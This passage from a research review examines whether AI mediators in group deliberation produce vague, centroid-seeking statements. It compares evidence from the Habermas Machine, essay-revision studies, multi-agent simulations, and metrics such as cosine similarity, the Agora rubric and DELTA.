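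They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, which are trained to score answers. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally, and among those on which raters disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one answer well above others that people like equally well, and training on its scores could teach a language model to repeat that answer. This is a particular concern for AI mediators, since they work with people who disagree.

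### Drift that misses the middle

If a model is centroid-seeking, its text should move towards the middle of what people wrote. Abdulhai, White and colleagues found evidence both for and against this in two experiments on essays (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026).

In the first, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly allowed 55 of them to use a language model. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those of people without access. The model may not have caused this apparent drift towards the centre, because the researchers assigned only access at random and participants decided how much to use it. People without a firm view may have been happier to let the model write for them. Light users, who used it mainly for information or advice, wrote essays similar to those of people without access.

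The second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the editing. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three models to revise them using an expert's feedback. The students had revised the same essays themselves, making small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes that mostly went in one direction, and the revised essays ended up in a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. If the models had been averaging, the essays would have moved towards the middle of the human ones.

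This movement was probably partly stylistic. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, and personal anecdotes often disappeared. But the content changed too, usually in favour of self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The new sentence is more confident and implies that the cars will eventually arrive.

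Each essay had a single author, so Abdulhai and colleagues did not test how a model combines opposing views. Their results suggest that a model can pull text towards a position of its own, which may not be near the middle of a group's opinions. If a mediator did this, its statements would be similar from group to group even when the groups' opinions differed, and participants might mistake the model's tendencies for common ground.

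### Groups made entirely of models

Some researchers replace the human participants with language models to see whether models converge more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) re-ran 100 human discussions of the Wason card task with model agents. In this puzzle, players see one side of several cards and decide which ones they must turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". For this rule, the correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. Each agent started with the answer one human participant had given before the discussion, and the agents then discussed the task.

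How often the human groups reached full consensus depends on how one counts people who stayed silent, and about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The figure ranges from 24% to 57%. Shao therefore emphasises two narrower comparisons:

| Comparison | Human groups in full consensus | Gap, chat mode | Gap, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which everybody spoke | 51.1% | +34.1 points | +44.4 points |
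| 98 groups, counting only submitted answers | 52.0% | +34.0 points | +43.9 points |

Both modes used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But the comparison planned in advance, which covered all 100 groups, showed larger gaps of 62 and 72 points. The narrower comparisons are more cautious because they remove much of the effect of silent participants.

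The agents usually reached consensus, whether or not their answer was correct. On the original puzzle, 84% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on the correct answer and 12% on a wrong one. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" while keeping the logic the same. Nearly all the groups still reached consensus, but 74% agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7% on the correct one. The agents had presumably done better on the original puzzle because they knew the classic solution from their training.

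Conversation changed the level of agreement much more in chat mode than in reasoning mode. In chat mode, 31% of groups ended with identical answers when the agents could not see one another's messages, compared with 87% when they could. The share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups gave identical answers even without seeing any messages, so most of their agreement on this puzzle came from solving it in the same way. Agreement among copies of one model can therefore mean very little, because their answers are not independent.

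The agents agreed on exact sets of cards, so none of this is evidence of vague wording. It also concerns a puzzle with a correct answer. Shao also used agents to re-run five classroom discussions, with 20 people in all, about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents converged less than the people had and changed their starting opinions less. Five groups are too few to establish much, but a larger benchmark, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, also found differences in both directions. It covers 1,980 discussions among five agents each, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' perspectives were far less diverse than those of human groups, scoring 6.5 against 18.8, but they moved further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together.

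Researchers who test a mediator with simulated participants could thus overestimate or underestimate how much a real group would agree. Chooi and colleagues' simulated voters are useful for comparing selection rules on the same set of preferences, but only real participants can show how much disagreement a mediator would face.

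## How can vagueness and centrality be measured?

A bland statement is both central and vague, so a test for blandness must measure both properties. No common score captures both, and some capture neither very well. Each score gives the wrong result for some statements, and these counterexamples are the quickest way to see what the score measures.

### Distance from the centroid

An obvious way to measure centrality is to compare the group statement's embedding with the centroid of the participants' opinion embeddings, usually by cosine similarity.

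Embeddings mostly record what a text is about. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about a grant programme. One says that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available", and their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem partly to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which covers topic but leaves out negation.

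Telling the embedding model which side to look for doesn't solve this. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments that the best model retrieved were about the right claim but on the wrong side. A model that ignored stance would get about half wrong if both sides had equally many arguments. Further training cut these errors to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share of retrieved arguments that were about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

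If everyone in a group wants the minimum wage to rise to $15, the statement "The minimum wage should not rise to $15" could be very close to the centroid, even though nobody in the group believes it. It is safer to place each opinion and the statement on a scale from strong opposition to strong support and compare their positions, but vague statements may land in the middle by default.

### Why average similarity favours the middle

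Some researchers treat similarity to the participants' opinions as a measure of success. In *Self-Agreement*, Ding and Ito (2023) had the language model GPT-3 write several candidate agreements for each set of opinions, and kept the one with the highest total similarity to those opinions. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) used average similarity to compare three chat models as facilitators. Thirty students held 75 discussions in pairs, on questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in healthcare. The model proposed a consensus and revised it until both students accepted or the discussion ended. The average similarity between the students' initial opinions and the final proposal was 0.70 for ChatGPT 4.0, 0.61 for AI21 Jamba and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles concluded that ChatGPT was the most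 effective facilitator.

A little algebra shows why this score favours central statements. Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so we can scale them all to length 1. The similarity of an opinion *x* to a statement *y* is then their dot product, *x*·*y*, and the average over *n* opinions is

(*x*₁·*y* + *x*₂·*y* + … + *x*ₙ·*y*) / *n* = *c*·*y*,

where *c* is the centroid of the scaled opinions. The opinions are fixed, so the score depends only on the direction of *y*, and it is highest when *y* points the same way as *c*. Average similarity is therefore just another way of measuring closeness to the centroid.

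Suppose two people's opinions are at right angles. A statement that repeats one opinion has a similarity of 1 to it and 0 to the other, so it scores 0.5. A statement halfway between them scores 0.71, whether or not either person would accept it. Now add a third person who shares the first one's opinion. The halfway statement still scores 0.71, but a statement with a similarity of 0.89 to the two who agree and 0.45 to the other person gets the best score, 0.75. The score can improve as the statement moves away from the minority.

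The highest possible score also depends on how much the group initially agreed. For two opinions with similarity *s*, it is √((1 + *s*)/2), which is 0.71 if *s* is 0 and 0.89 if *s* is 0.6. A model can therefore look like a better facilitator because its pairs already agreed more. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles divided the discussions evenly among the models, but the students arranged their own sessions and chose their own questions, so initial agreement may have differed between models.

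An agreement can also be very similar to opinions that openly conflict. In one of Ding and Ito's examples, three opinions named India, China and the United States, respectively, as the country with the top development indicators. GPT-3's "agreement" was that all three were countries with top development indicators, followed by the reasons given for each. This avoids the question of which country comes first, but it repeats most of the words in the opinions, so an embedding would probably place it close to all three. Across the test questions, agreements written by Ding and Ito's own model scored 0.86 when the opinions were compatible and 0.81 when they conflicted, a surprisingly small difference.

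Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles acknowledge that cosine similarity may miss qualitative aspects of agreement. The number of rounds is better evidence for their conclusion, because both students had to accept the proposal. Discussions with ChatGPT never took more than three rounds of revision, while some with the other models took four or five. But this is evidence of how acceptable the proposals were, and two students can quickly accept a proposal with very little content.

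### Unusual text and concrete words

Vagueness needs a different measure, such as the improbability score that Iso and colleagues used for summaries of reviews. The score is the negative logarithm of a text's probability under a language model. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Longer texts are less probable, so they score higher even if they have no substance. Suppose a language model gives each word of a ten-word proposal a probability of 1/8, and each word of a forty-word platitude a probability of 1/4. The proposal contains 10 × 3 = 30 bits and the platitude 40 × 2 = 80. Dividing by the number of words puts the proposal ahead, with 3 bits per word to the platitude's 2.

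That correction doesn't help with odd phrasing. "Let wages blossom like orchards" is improbable but commits nobody to anything, whereas "raise the minimum wage to $15" is a familiar phrase with a definite meaning. Improbability is better for detecting boilerplate, such as near-identical summaries of different restaurants, than for judging whether a proposal is specific.

Another option is to measure how concrete a text's words are. Psychologists have compiled a list of about 40,000 English words that people rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and a program can average the ratings of the words in a text. But the ratings reflect whether people can perceive what a word refers to, which has little to do with whether a rule is clear. "Bread on every table and a roof over every head" is full of concrete nouns, but a legislator couldn't tell what it required. Conversely, one of the university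 policies that Dong and colleagues wrote for their experiments uses abstract words but follows a widely used legal test. It prohibits speech "directed at inciting imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it.

An experiment on how groups name shapes illustrates the same gap. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on people and language-model agents who described an abstract figure to one another in random pairs over 40 rounds. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with mostly agents settled on "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Average concreteness fell from 2.99 to 2.72. Chen and colleagues consider the geometric descriptions harder to ground in shared experience, which is plausible. But less concrete wording can be more precise, since someone who had to draw the figure might well prefer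 a list of its parts to "a sitting rabbit".

### Ratings by people and models

Evaluators can also ask people what they think of a statement. Bakker and colleagues told participants to rate the quality of the writing regardless of how much they agreed with it. In principle, this separates quality from agreement. But a well-written platitude could still get a high rating, so evaluators who want to measure vagueness have to ask about it specifically.

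Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, did this with two language models as judges. Habermolt is a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The judges rated statements from 1 to 5 for actionability:

- 1 is a pure principle.
- 2 is a direction without specifics.
- 3 is a concrete plan that lacks something important, such as a deadline or a means of enforcement.
- 4 is detailed enough for a civil servant to draft a regulation from it.
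- 5 reads like legislation.

These descriptions made a large difference. With an earlier prompt that lacked them, 95% of the ratings from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, were 2s.

The judges still differed in how high their ratings were. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, and GPT-5.4 mini gave all ten a higher average rating than Claude Haiku did. Both gave their highest average to a prompt that demanded specifics, but GPT-5.4 mini's average was 3.9 and Claude Haiku's was 2.9. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than any single rating.

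On a second measure, the judges disagreed about the direction of the result as well. For each participant's agent, they decided whether a statement represented the user's views better than a baseline statement did. GPT-5.4 mini chose the statements from the prompt for specifics in only 26% of these comparisons, while Claude Haiku chose them in 87%. With only one judge, Low and colleagues could have concluded that asking for specifics made statements either much less or much more representative, depending on the judge.

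### The Agora rubric

Ravi and colleagues used a more detailed rubric to grade the policies that students drafted in Agora. A language model predicted how strongly each of 90 people, whom an AI interviewer had questioned earlier, would support a draft. The rubric scores a draft's quality separately from this predicted support, on four scales:

| Scale | Range | What earns the highest score |
|---|---|---|
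| Validity (*V*) | 0–1 | A genuine policy statement |
| Specificity (*S*) | 0–3 | Several concrete details, such as who pays or when it starts |
| Justification (*J*) | 0–2 | At least one complete reason for the proposal |
| Perspective acknowledgment (*P*) | 0–1 | Recognition of a competing concern |

The overall quality score is

*Q* = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) / 3.

Validity acts as a filter, so a nonsensical entry scores zero regardless of its other scores. The other three scales have equal weight because Ravi and colleagues found no strong theoretical reason to favour one of them.

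Equal weighting has an odd consequence. These are the scores that four valid statements would get on a straightforward reading of the rubric:

| Statement | *S* | *J* | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone who works should be fairly paid." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Raise the minimum wage to $15." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| "Workers need decent pay, small firms need to survive, and both deserve attention." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
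| "The minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour over three years, with tax relief for firms with fewer than 20 employees." | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The third statement scores higher than the second, even though it contains no proposal, because mentioning a competing concern adds as many points as a perfect specificity score. Anyone measuring vagueness should therefore use the specificity scale alone.

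Claude Opus 4.6 scored the statements. Its agreement with two human coders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 for specificity and 0.83 for perspective acknowledgment. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The check used only 12 statements, the same ones the coders had used to refine the instructions, so agreement on new statements could be lower.

Scoring quality separately from support showed a difference that couldn't be seen from support alone. Some of the 44 students could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups ended with about 70% to 75% predicted support, but average quality was 0.46 for students who could hear the explanations and 0.35 for the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). It came mostly from perspective acknowledgment,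 which averaged 0.59 in the first group and 0.31 in the second, while specificity was similar in both. One student who couldn't hear the explanations described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to gain support.

### DELTA: disagreement over what a text implies

The most direct way to test whether a statement is vague is to check whether people agree on how to apply it. Dong and colleagues built their measure, DELTA, on this idea. They give raters a policy and some concrete cases, and ask whether the policy permits each case. If raters with different outlooks give the same answers, the policy is clear, even if its wording sounds vague.

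Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The verdict is 1 if the rater answers yes only to the first, 0 if the rater answers yes only to the second, and ½ if both answers are the same. The ½ verdict is for cases the policy doesn't settle. For example, a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course material, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

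If *m* is the mean verdict on a case, the case's score is

4*m*(1 − *m*),

and the policy's DELTA score is the average over all the cases. The formula comes from the chance that two raters conflict. If each independently says yes with probability *m*, the chance that one says yes and the other no is 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is never more than ½. Doubling it gives a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1.

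Suppose four people are applying the statement "Everyone who works should be fairly paid". The first case is a law that freezes the minimum wage. Two people think the statement permits this and two think it doesn't, so the verdicts are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, and the score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. The second case is a law that raises the minimum wage to $15. Three people think the statement permits it and one doesn't, so the verdicts are 1, 1, 1, 0, the mean is 0.75, and the score is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The DELTA score over the two cases is 0.875. A statement calling for a rise to $15 would do much better on the first case, with a score of 0, because all four people should see that it rules out a freeze.

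A single dissenter has a large effect on the score in a small group. One dissenter in a group of four produces a score of 0.75, while one in a group of thirty produces about 0.13.

The score divides exactly into two parts. If *x* is an individual rater's verdict, then

4*m*(1 − *m*) = 4 × (average of *x*(1 − *x*)) + 4 × (variance of *x*).

The first part measures each rater's own uncertainty. It is zero when every verdict is 0 or 1, and it grows with the number of half verdicts. The second part measures disagreement between raters.

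| Verdicts | Raters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first two rows have the same score but probably need different remedies. With verdicts of 1, 1, 0, 0, everyone is sure what the statement means, but they disagree, as a café owner and a cleaner might over "fairly paid". More precise wording would reveal the disagreement and might reduce support for the statement. With four verdicts of 0.5, nobody can tell what the statement implies, and adding a missing detail may be enough to fix it. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra context reduced individuals' uncertainty, while deliberation reduced disagreement between people.

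### How well DELTA works

Collecting human verdicts is laborious, so Dong and colleagues also built a simulated version. GPT-5 takes pairs of policies and writes cases that comply with one but violate the other, so the test focuses on their differences. It also generates 30 stakeholders in pairs with opposing interests, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers the questions in the role of each stakeholder. The researchers chose a model that answers without extended reasoning because reasoning tends to make the simulated raters agree. The scores therefore depend partly on which model simulates the raters.

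To validate this version, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on campus speech, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to the legal test for incitement. The cases were 20 real controversies, including one over a professor's display of a pro-police flag on his office door. Thirty American adults, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The researchers told them to apply the policy as written, like a referee, and to set aside their own opinion of the speech.

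The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means that they put the policies in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. This correlation is moderate, and with only 20 policies, its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.05 to 0.76 by a standard approximation. The alternatives did worse. The concreteness list had little relationship with the human scores, and direct ratings of ambiguity by language models had only a weak one. Explaining DELTA's logic to the models and asking them to estimate the likely disagreement didn't produce good ratings either.

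Direct ratings probably fail because precise-sounding language can hide a dispute. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring new commercial developments to achieve "net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion". The wording sounds like a regulation, but people could disagree about whether a developer may buy carbon offsets abroad, or whether a building with shops below flats counts as commercial.

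They then constructed 20 policies based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic to exploit this weakness. Ten policies used loose, rhetorical language but referred to features of a proposal that both sides would recognise. The other ten used concrete, administrative language but depended on terms that the two sides interpreted differently. Simulated DELTA ranked the first ten as the ten least ambiguous. Direct ratings by language models put the 20 policies in nearly the reverse order.

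This shows that direct ratings can be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that DELTA is right. Dong and colleagues designed the set to expose flaws in direct ratings, and they wrote the simulated raters so that the two sides would disagree about the contested terms. They don't claim that DELTA would do well on a test designed to expose its own flaws.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to construct, because the score depends heavily on the cases. If people are asked whether a precise statement about the minimum wage permits a change to pensions, they may all answer that it neither permits nor prohibits the change. Every verdict is then ½, and the case gets the maximum score for ambiguity even though the statement is just not about pensions. Easy cases lower the score. Everybody would agree that "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" rules out paying someone nothing for a month's work, so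 that case would score 0.

DELTA scores are therefore comparable only between policies that the same raters judged on the same cases, and there is no cutoff score for calling a statement vague. Adding raters and cases makes the ranking more stable. On the campus policies, rankings from 10 cases and 10 simulated raters had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with those from the full set of 20 cases and 30 raters. But this correlation only compares the simulation with itself, and the human check covers one subject in one country. Dong and colleagues also applied simulated DELTA to statements from real deliberations, but had no human DELTA scores to compare with the results.

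DELTA also measures only vagueness. A compromise of $15 over three years and a demand for $30 immediately could both score close to zero, so an evaluator would need a separate measure of stance to tell which was central.

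## How bland are statements from a mediator trained to win endorsement?

Two large projects have asked people to rate statements from a mediator trained to win their approval. Bakker and colleagues ran the first, and several of them later built the Habermas Machine. Both projects included tests that a purely generic statement should fail, though neither scored its statements for ambiguity as DELTA does. The Habermas Machine project also measured where its statements stood between the two sides of a question.

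### Choosing drafts for approval

Bakker and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022. They told participants that a high-quality statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position. When they fine-tuned the drafting model on highly rated statements, they deliberately ignored agreement so that the drafts would keep a variety of stances. The system used approval only afterwards, when picking one of 16 drafts.

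This made it possible to test what the selection step adds. Groups of five rated statements from four versions of the system:

| Version | Statements less divisive than the bare position | Discussions with a unanimously accepted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, instructions only | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Original model, with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, single draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
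| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 drafts | **65.6%** | **40.8%** |

The bare position is the question turned into a claim, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." The figures cover only the discussions, about half of the total, in which participants took different sides on that position. A statement counts as unanimously accepted if everyone at least somewhat agreed with it.

The last two versions use the same drafting model, so the gain of about nine points in unanimous acceptance comes from the selection step. That is also the step that could favor vague statements, since a person who rejects "We should lower the speed limit" might accept almost any softer wording. However, quality ratings also rose at this step, which is hard to explain if the system was choosing platitudes with no position to justify. And in 59% of the divided discussions, no statement from the best version satisfied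 everybody, so the system had not found wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

Neither point is conclusive. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred the selected statements. They also suggest that participants may have rated some statements as high quality just because they agreed with them.

### Leaving people out

A statement could win approval because most people would accept it, regardless of what the group wrote. To check whether this was happening, Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the system without telling the participants. All five people then rated the resulting statement.

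If the system wrote only platitudes, people would agree with its statements just as much when it hadn't read their opinions. A café owner, for example, would find "Everyone who works should be fairly paid" equally acceptable either way. People whose opinions were left out should agree less only if the statement contains something that depends on the opinions the system did read.

People who were left out agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was only 0.10 points, and its interval included zero. They therefore judged the writing about as highly as the others did, but liked the content less.

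This rules out pure boilerplate. The half-point gap is an average over all the questions, and about half of them did not divide the group. On those, a person who was left out would probably have agreed with the others anyway. If there was no gap on those questions, the gap on the divisive ones must have been almost a full point. It is hard to judge whether that is large, because the experiment had no human-written group statements for comparison.

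The exclusion test also detects tailoring, which is different from precision. "Employers have had their own way for too long" would annoy a café owner whose opinion the system hadn't read, but it commits nobody to anything. A system that proposed $15 an hour over three years to every group in the country would produce specific statements, but its average gap would be zero, because the same people would dislike the proposal whether or not the system had read their opinions.

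### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, which *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes, also separates writing from selection. The drafting model is again Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and the reward model is a much smaller version with 1.4 billion. Groups of up to five people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each:

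1. Each person privately writes an opinion, which is 65 words long on average.
2. The machine drafts candidates and picks several winners by simulated election, using predicted rankings. The participants' own rankings then decide which winner becomes the initial group statement.
3. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The drafting model reads the critiques along with the opinions and the initial statement, and writes revised candidates, which go through the same two elections.
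4. The participants choose between the initial statement and the revised one.

The critiques let participants object that the statement is empty, which participants in the earlier experiments couldn't do. In the three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time.

Participants might have preferred the revised statement just because they had put effort into it. The researchers tested this in another experiment, in which 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. As in the exclusion test, a machine that produced the same generic text for everybody would not have benefited from the critiques.

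When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election seems to have contributed most to its high endorsement. The machine's success therefore depends heavily on selecting for predicted approval, the step that critics suspect of favouring vague statements.

### The comparison with human mediators

The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and were promised a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

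The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105. Greater length made statements more popular, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length.

According to the abstract, participants found the machine's statements more informative, but this judgement came from 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions. These raters also found the machine's statements clearer, less illogical, and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

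The informativeness ratings are the most direct evidence that the machine's statements weren't vague, because people are unlikely to call an empty statement informative. But the ratings show only that the machine did better than these human mediators, who were not professionals. Like the machine, the mediators were rewarded for approval, which favors leaving out anything contentious, so both sets of statements could have been fairly vague. The machine's statements were also 20% longer. The adjustment for length covered participants' agreement but not the outside raters' preference, so the extra words may explain part of that preference.

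A statement can also be informative without being specific. A rater could learn a lot from a paragraph that explains why some people want a lower voting age and others don't, even if it recommends nothing. This experiment had no critique phase, so the ratings apply only to first versions. Revision could have made the machine's statements more specific by adding details people asked for, or less specific by removing claims they objected to.

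### Groups that ended up on the same side

The participants' own positions also changed. Before and after the discussions, they rated how much they agreed with the bare position on each question. In the first main cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and it also rose similarly in the other two cohorts.

Reading other people's views doesn't seem to be enough to produce this effect. In a further experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups were no more united afterwards. But human mediators may have the same effect as the machine. The researchers found a similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's.

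A platitude is unlikely to make people change sides on whether 16-year-olds should vote, so the convergence suggests that the statements had some content. In 67% of rounds, participants also said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have chosen it because it was better written. They reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, so they must often have thought the group statement expressed their existing view well.

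Unanimity here means only that everyone was on the same side of a yes-or-no question. Five people could all favour a higher minimum wage and still disagree about the amount, so a rise in unanimity is weak evidence that the group agreed on anything a legislator could use.

### The stance score

The researchers used embeddings to measure where each statement stood on its question. They wrote a sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.", and an opposite one against. If *a* is the embedding of the sentence in favour and *b* is the embedding of the one against, the line from *b* to *a* runs from opposition to support. The stance score of a text with embedding *x* is its position along that line. On a scale where the sentence against scores 0 and the sentence in favour scores 1, this is

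*s*(*x*) = (*x* − *b*)·(*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|².

Embeddings mostly record what a text is about. The formula partly corrects for this by ignoring differences between texts at right angles to the line, which should include much of their subject matter. The stance scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the bare position, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. That is good enough for comparing averages across many groups, but not for judging a single statement.

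The scores of 96% of the group statements lay between the lowest and highest scores of the group's own opinions. If a sixth person from the same population joined a group of five, their opinion would fall within the range of the other five about 67% of the time, because they would have a one-in-six chance of scoring lowest and the same chance of scoring highest. The machine's statements were therefore more central than a typical individual opinion. But the range can be wide. If five people are at 1, 2, 2, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, any statement from 1 to 9 is within it.

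The weight given to minority opinions is more revealing. The researchers modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the group's opinion scores, with weights that sum to 1, and added up the minority's weights. For initial statements, the total was 0.29. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, so their opinions counted in proportion to their numbers.

If every opinion in a group has equal weight, the weighted average is the mean. The machine's first statements were therefore, on average, near the centroid of the opinions on this line. This is probably the best evidence that a trained mediator is centroid-seeking, at least in its stance. But this result is an average over many groups, so some statements may have leaned heavily towards the majority and others towards the minority.

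After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. Suppose the majority's opinions have an average score of 0.8 and the minority's have an average of 0.2. The initial statement would be at

0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.63,

and the revised one would be at about 0.58. The point halfway between the two camps is 0.5, so the critiques moved the statement about a third of the way from the mean to the halfway point. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision responds to the objections.

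It's not obvious why the first statements were so close to the mean. The voting rule should favour the median, which is on the majority's side, so the balance may come from the drafting model. Or the score may partly reflect how much space a statement gives to each side. A paragraph that supports the majority's view but uses a third of its length for the minority's reasons might get the same score as a real compromise.

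None of this measures specificity, since a precise compromise and a platitude could both score near the middle. Similarly, the minority's weight might rise because the machine added an exemption the minority wanted, or because it softened a sentence until the minority stopped objecting. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure such as DELTA, which Dong and colleagues have since applied to the machine's statements on eight topics.

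The researchers did use the stance score to check whether any slant in the machine's statements was shifting people's opinions. They held a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of 200 people from the United Kingdom, and every group discussed the same nine questions. On some questions, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for raising the minimum wage, for example, rose from 77% to 85%. If the machine had caused these shifts, groups whose statements leaned further towards one side should have moved further towards it, but the researchers found no significant relationship. This suggests that any slant had little effect on participants, but it doesn't show that the statements were neutral.

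### Influence without a statement

A language model can also influence a group by joining its conversation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money between charities. There was $7,200 to distribute among nine charities, three of which came up in each round. Each participant proposed a split, chatted with the others for five minutes and then proposed a final split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the actual donations.

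The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and had three conditions. In one, Gemini mainly summarised the discussion. In another, it intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement. The third had no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for improvement, since the median group scored 100 out of 100 after the discussion. The facilitators changed some of the decisions, however. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the interventionist facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators made 18 comparisons, so one or two large differences might be expected by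 chance, but both of these had *p*-values below 0.001.

The facilitators probably influenced outcomes by drawing attention to outlying proposals, which is almost the opposite of steering a group toward its average view. When Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that facilitators often repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. Repetition may have made an outlying proposal seem more legitimate, or turned it into a reference point for the rest of the discussion. A summariser can therefore change an outcome by repeating an extreme view, without proposing a compromise.

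Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to make the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show no such improvement. People in facilitated groups sent slightly fewer messages, and the messages were no more evenly divided among them. The experiments had no human facilitators for comparison and didn't measure how specific the facilitators' messages were, so they are not direct evidence about bland statements. They do show that measuring a group's satisfaction with the process, or its level of agreement, can fail to reveal a change in what the group decides.

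### Would newer models do better?

Chinchilla is very old by current standards, and the researchers collected the Habermas Machine's data between January and August 2023. They also tried a larger and newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions but no special training. Tessler and colleagues explain that it was worse at predicting preferences than the machine's small reward model, mainly because the reward model had learned from people's actual rankings in these discussions. That comparison tested how well the models predicted approval, so it doesn't show which would write more specific statements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is itself now out of date.

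There seems to be no published replication of the comparison with human mediators that uses a current model. The nearest equivalent is the Habermolt study by Low and colleagues, in which AI agents write opinions for their users, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The agents on the platform run on Gemini 3 Flash. Low and colleagues compared the winners of ten deliberations with statements that the same model produced in other ways. These are some of the scores from the study's two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

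| Method | Actionability out of 5 (GPT, Claude) | Judged more representative than the plain prompt (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 1.8, 1.4 | – |
| Election among the agents' statements | 2.2, 1.5 | 62%, 93% |
| One prompt asking for specifics | 3.9, 2.9 | 26%, 87% |
| Most disagreeable statement from a pool | 1.9, 1.2 | 13%, 11% |

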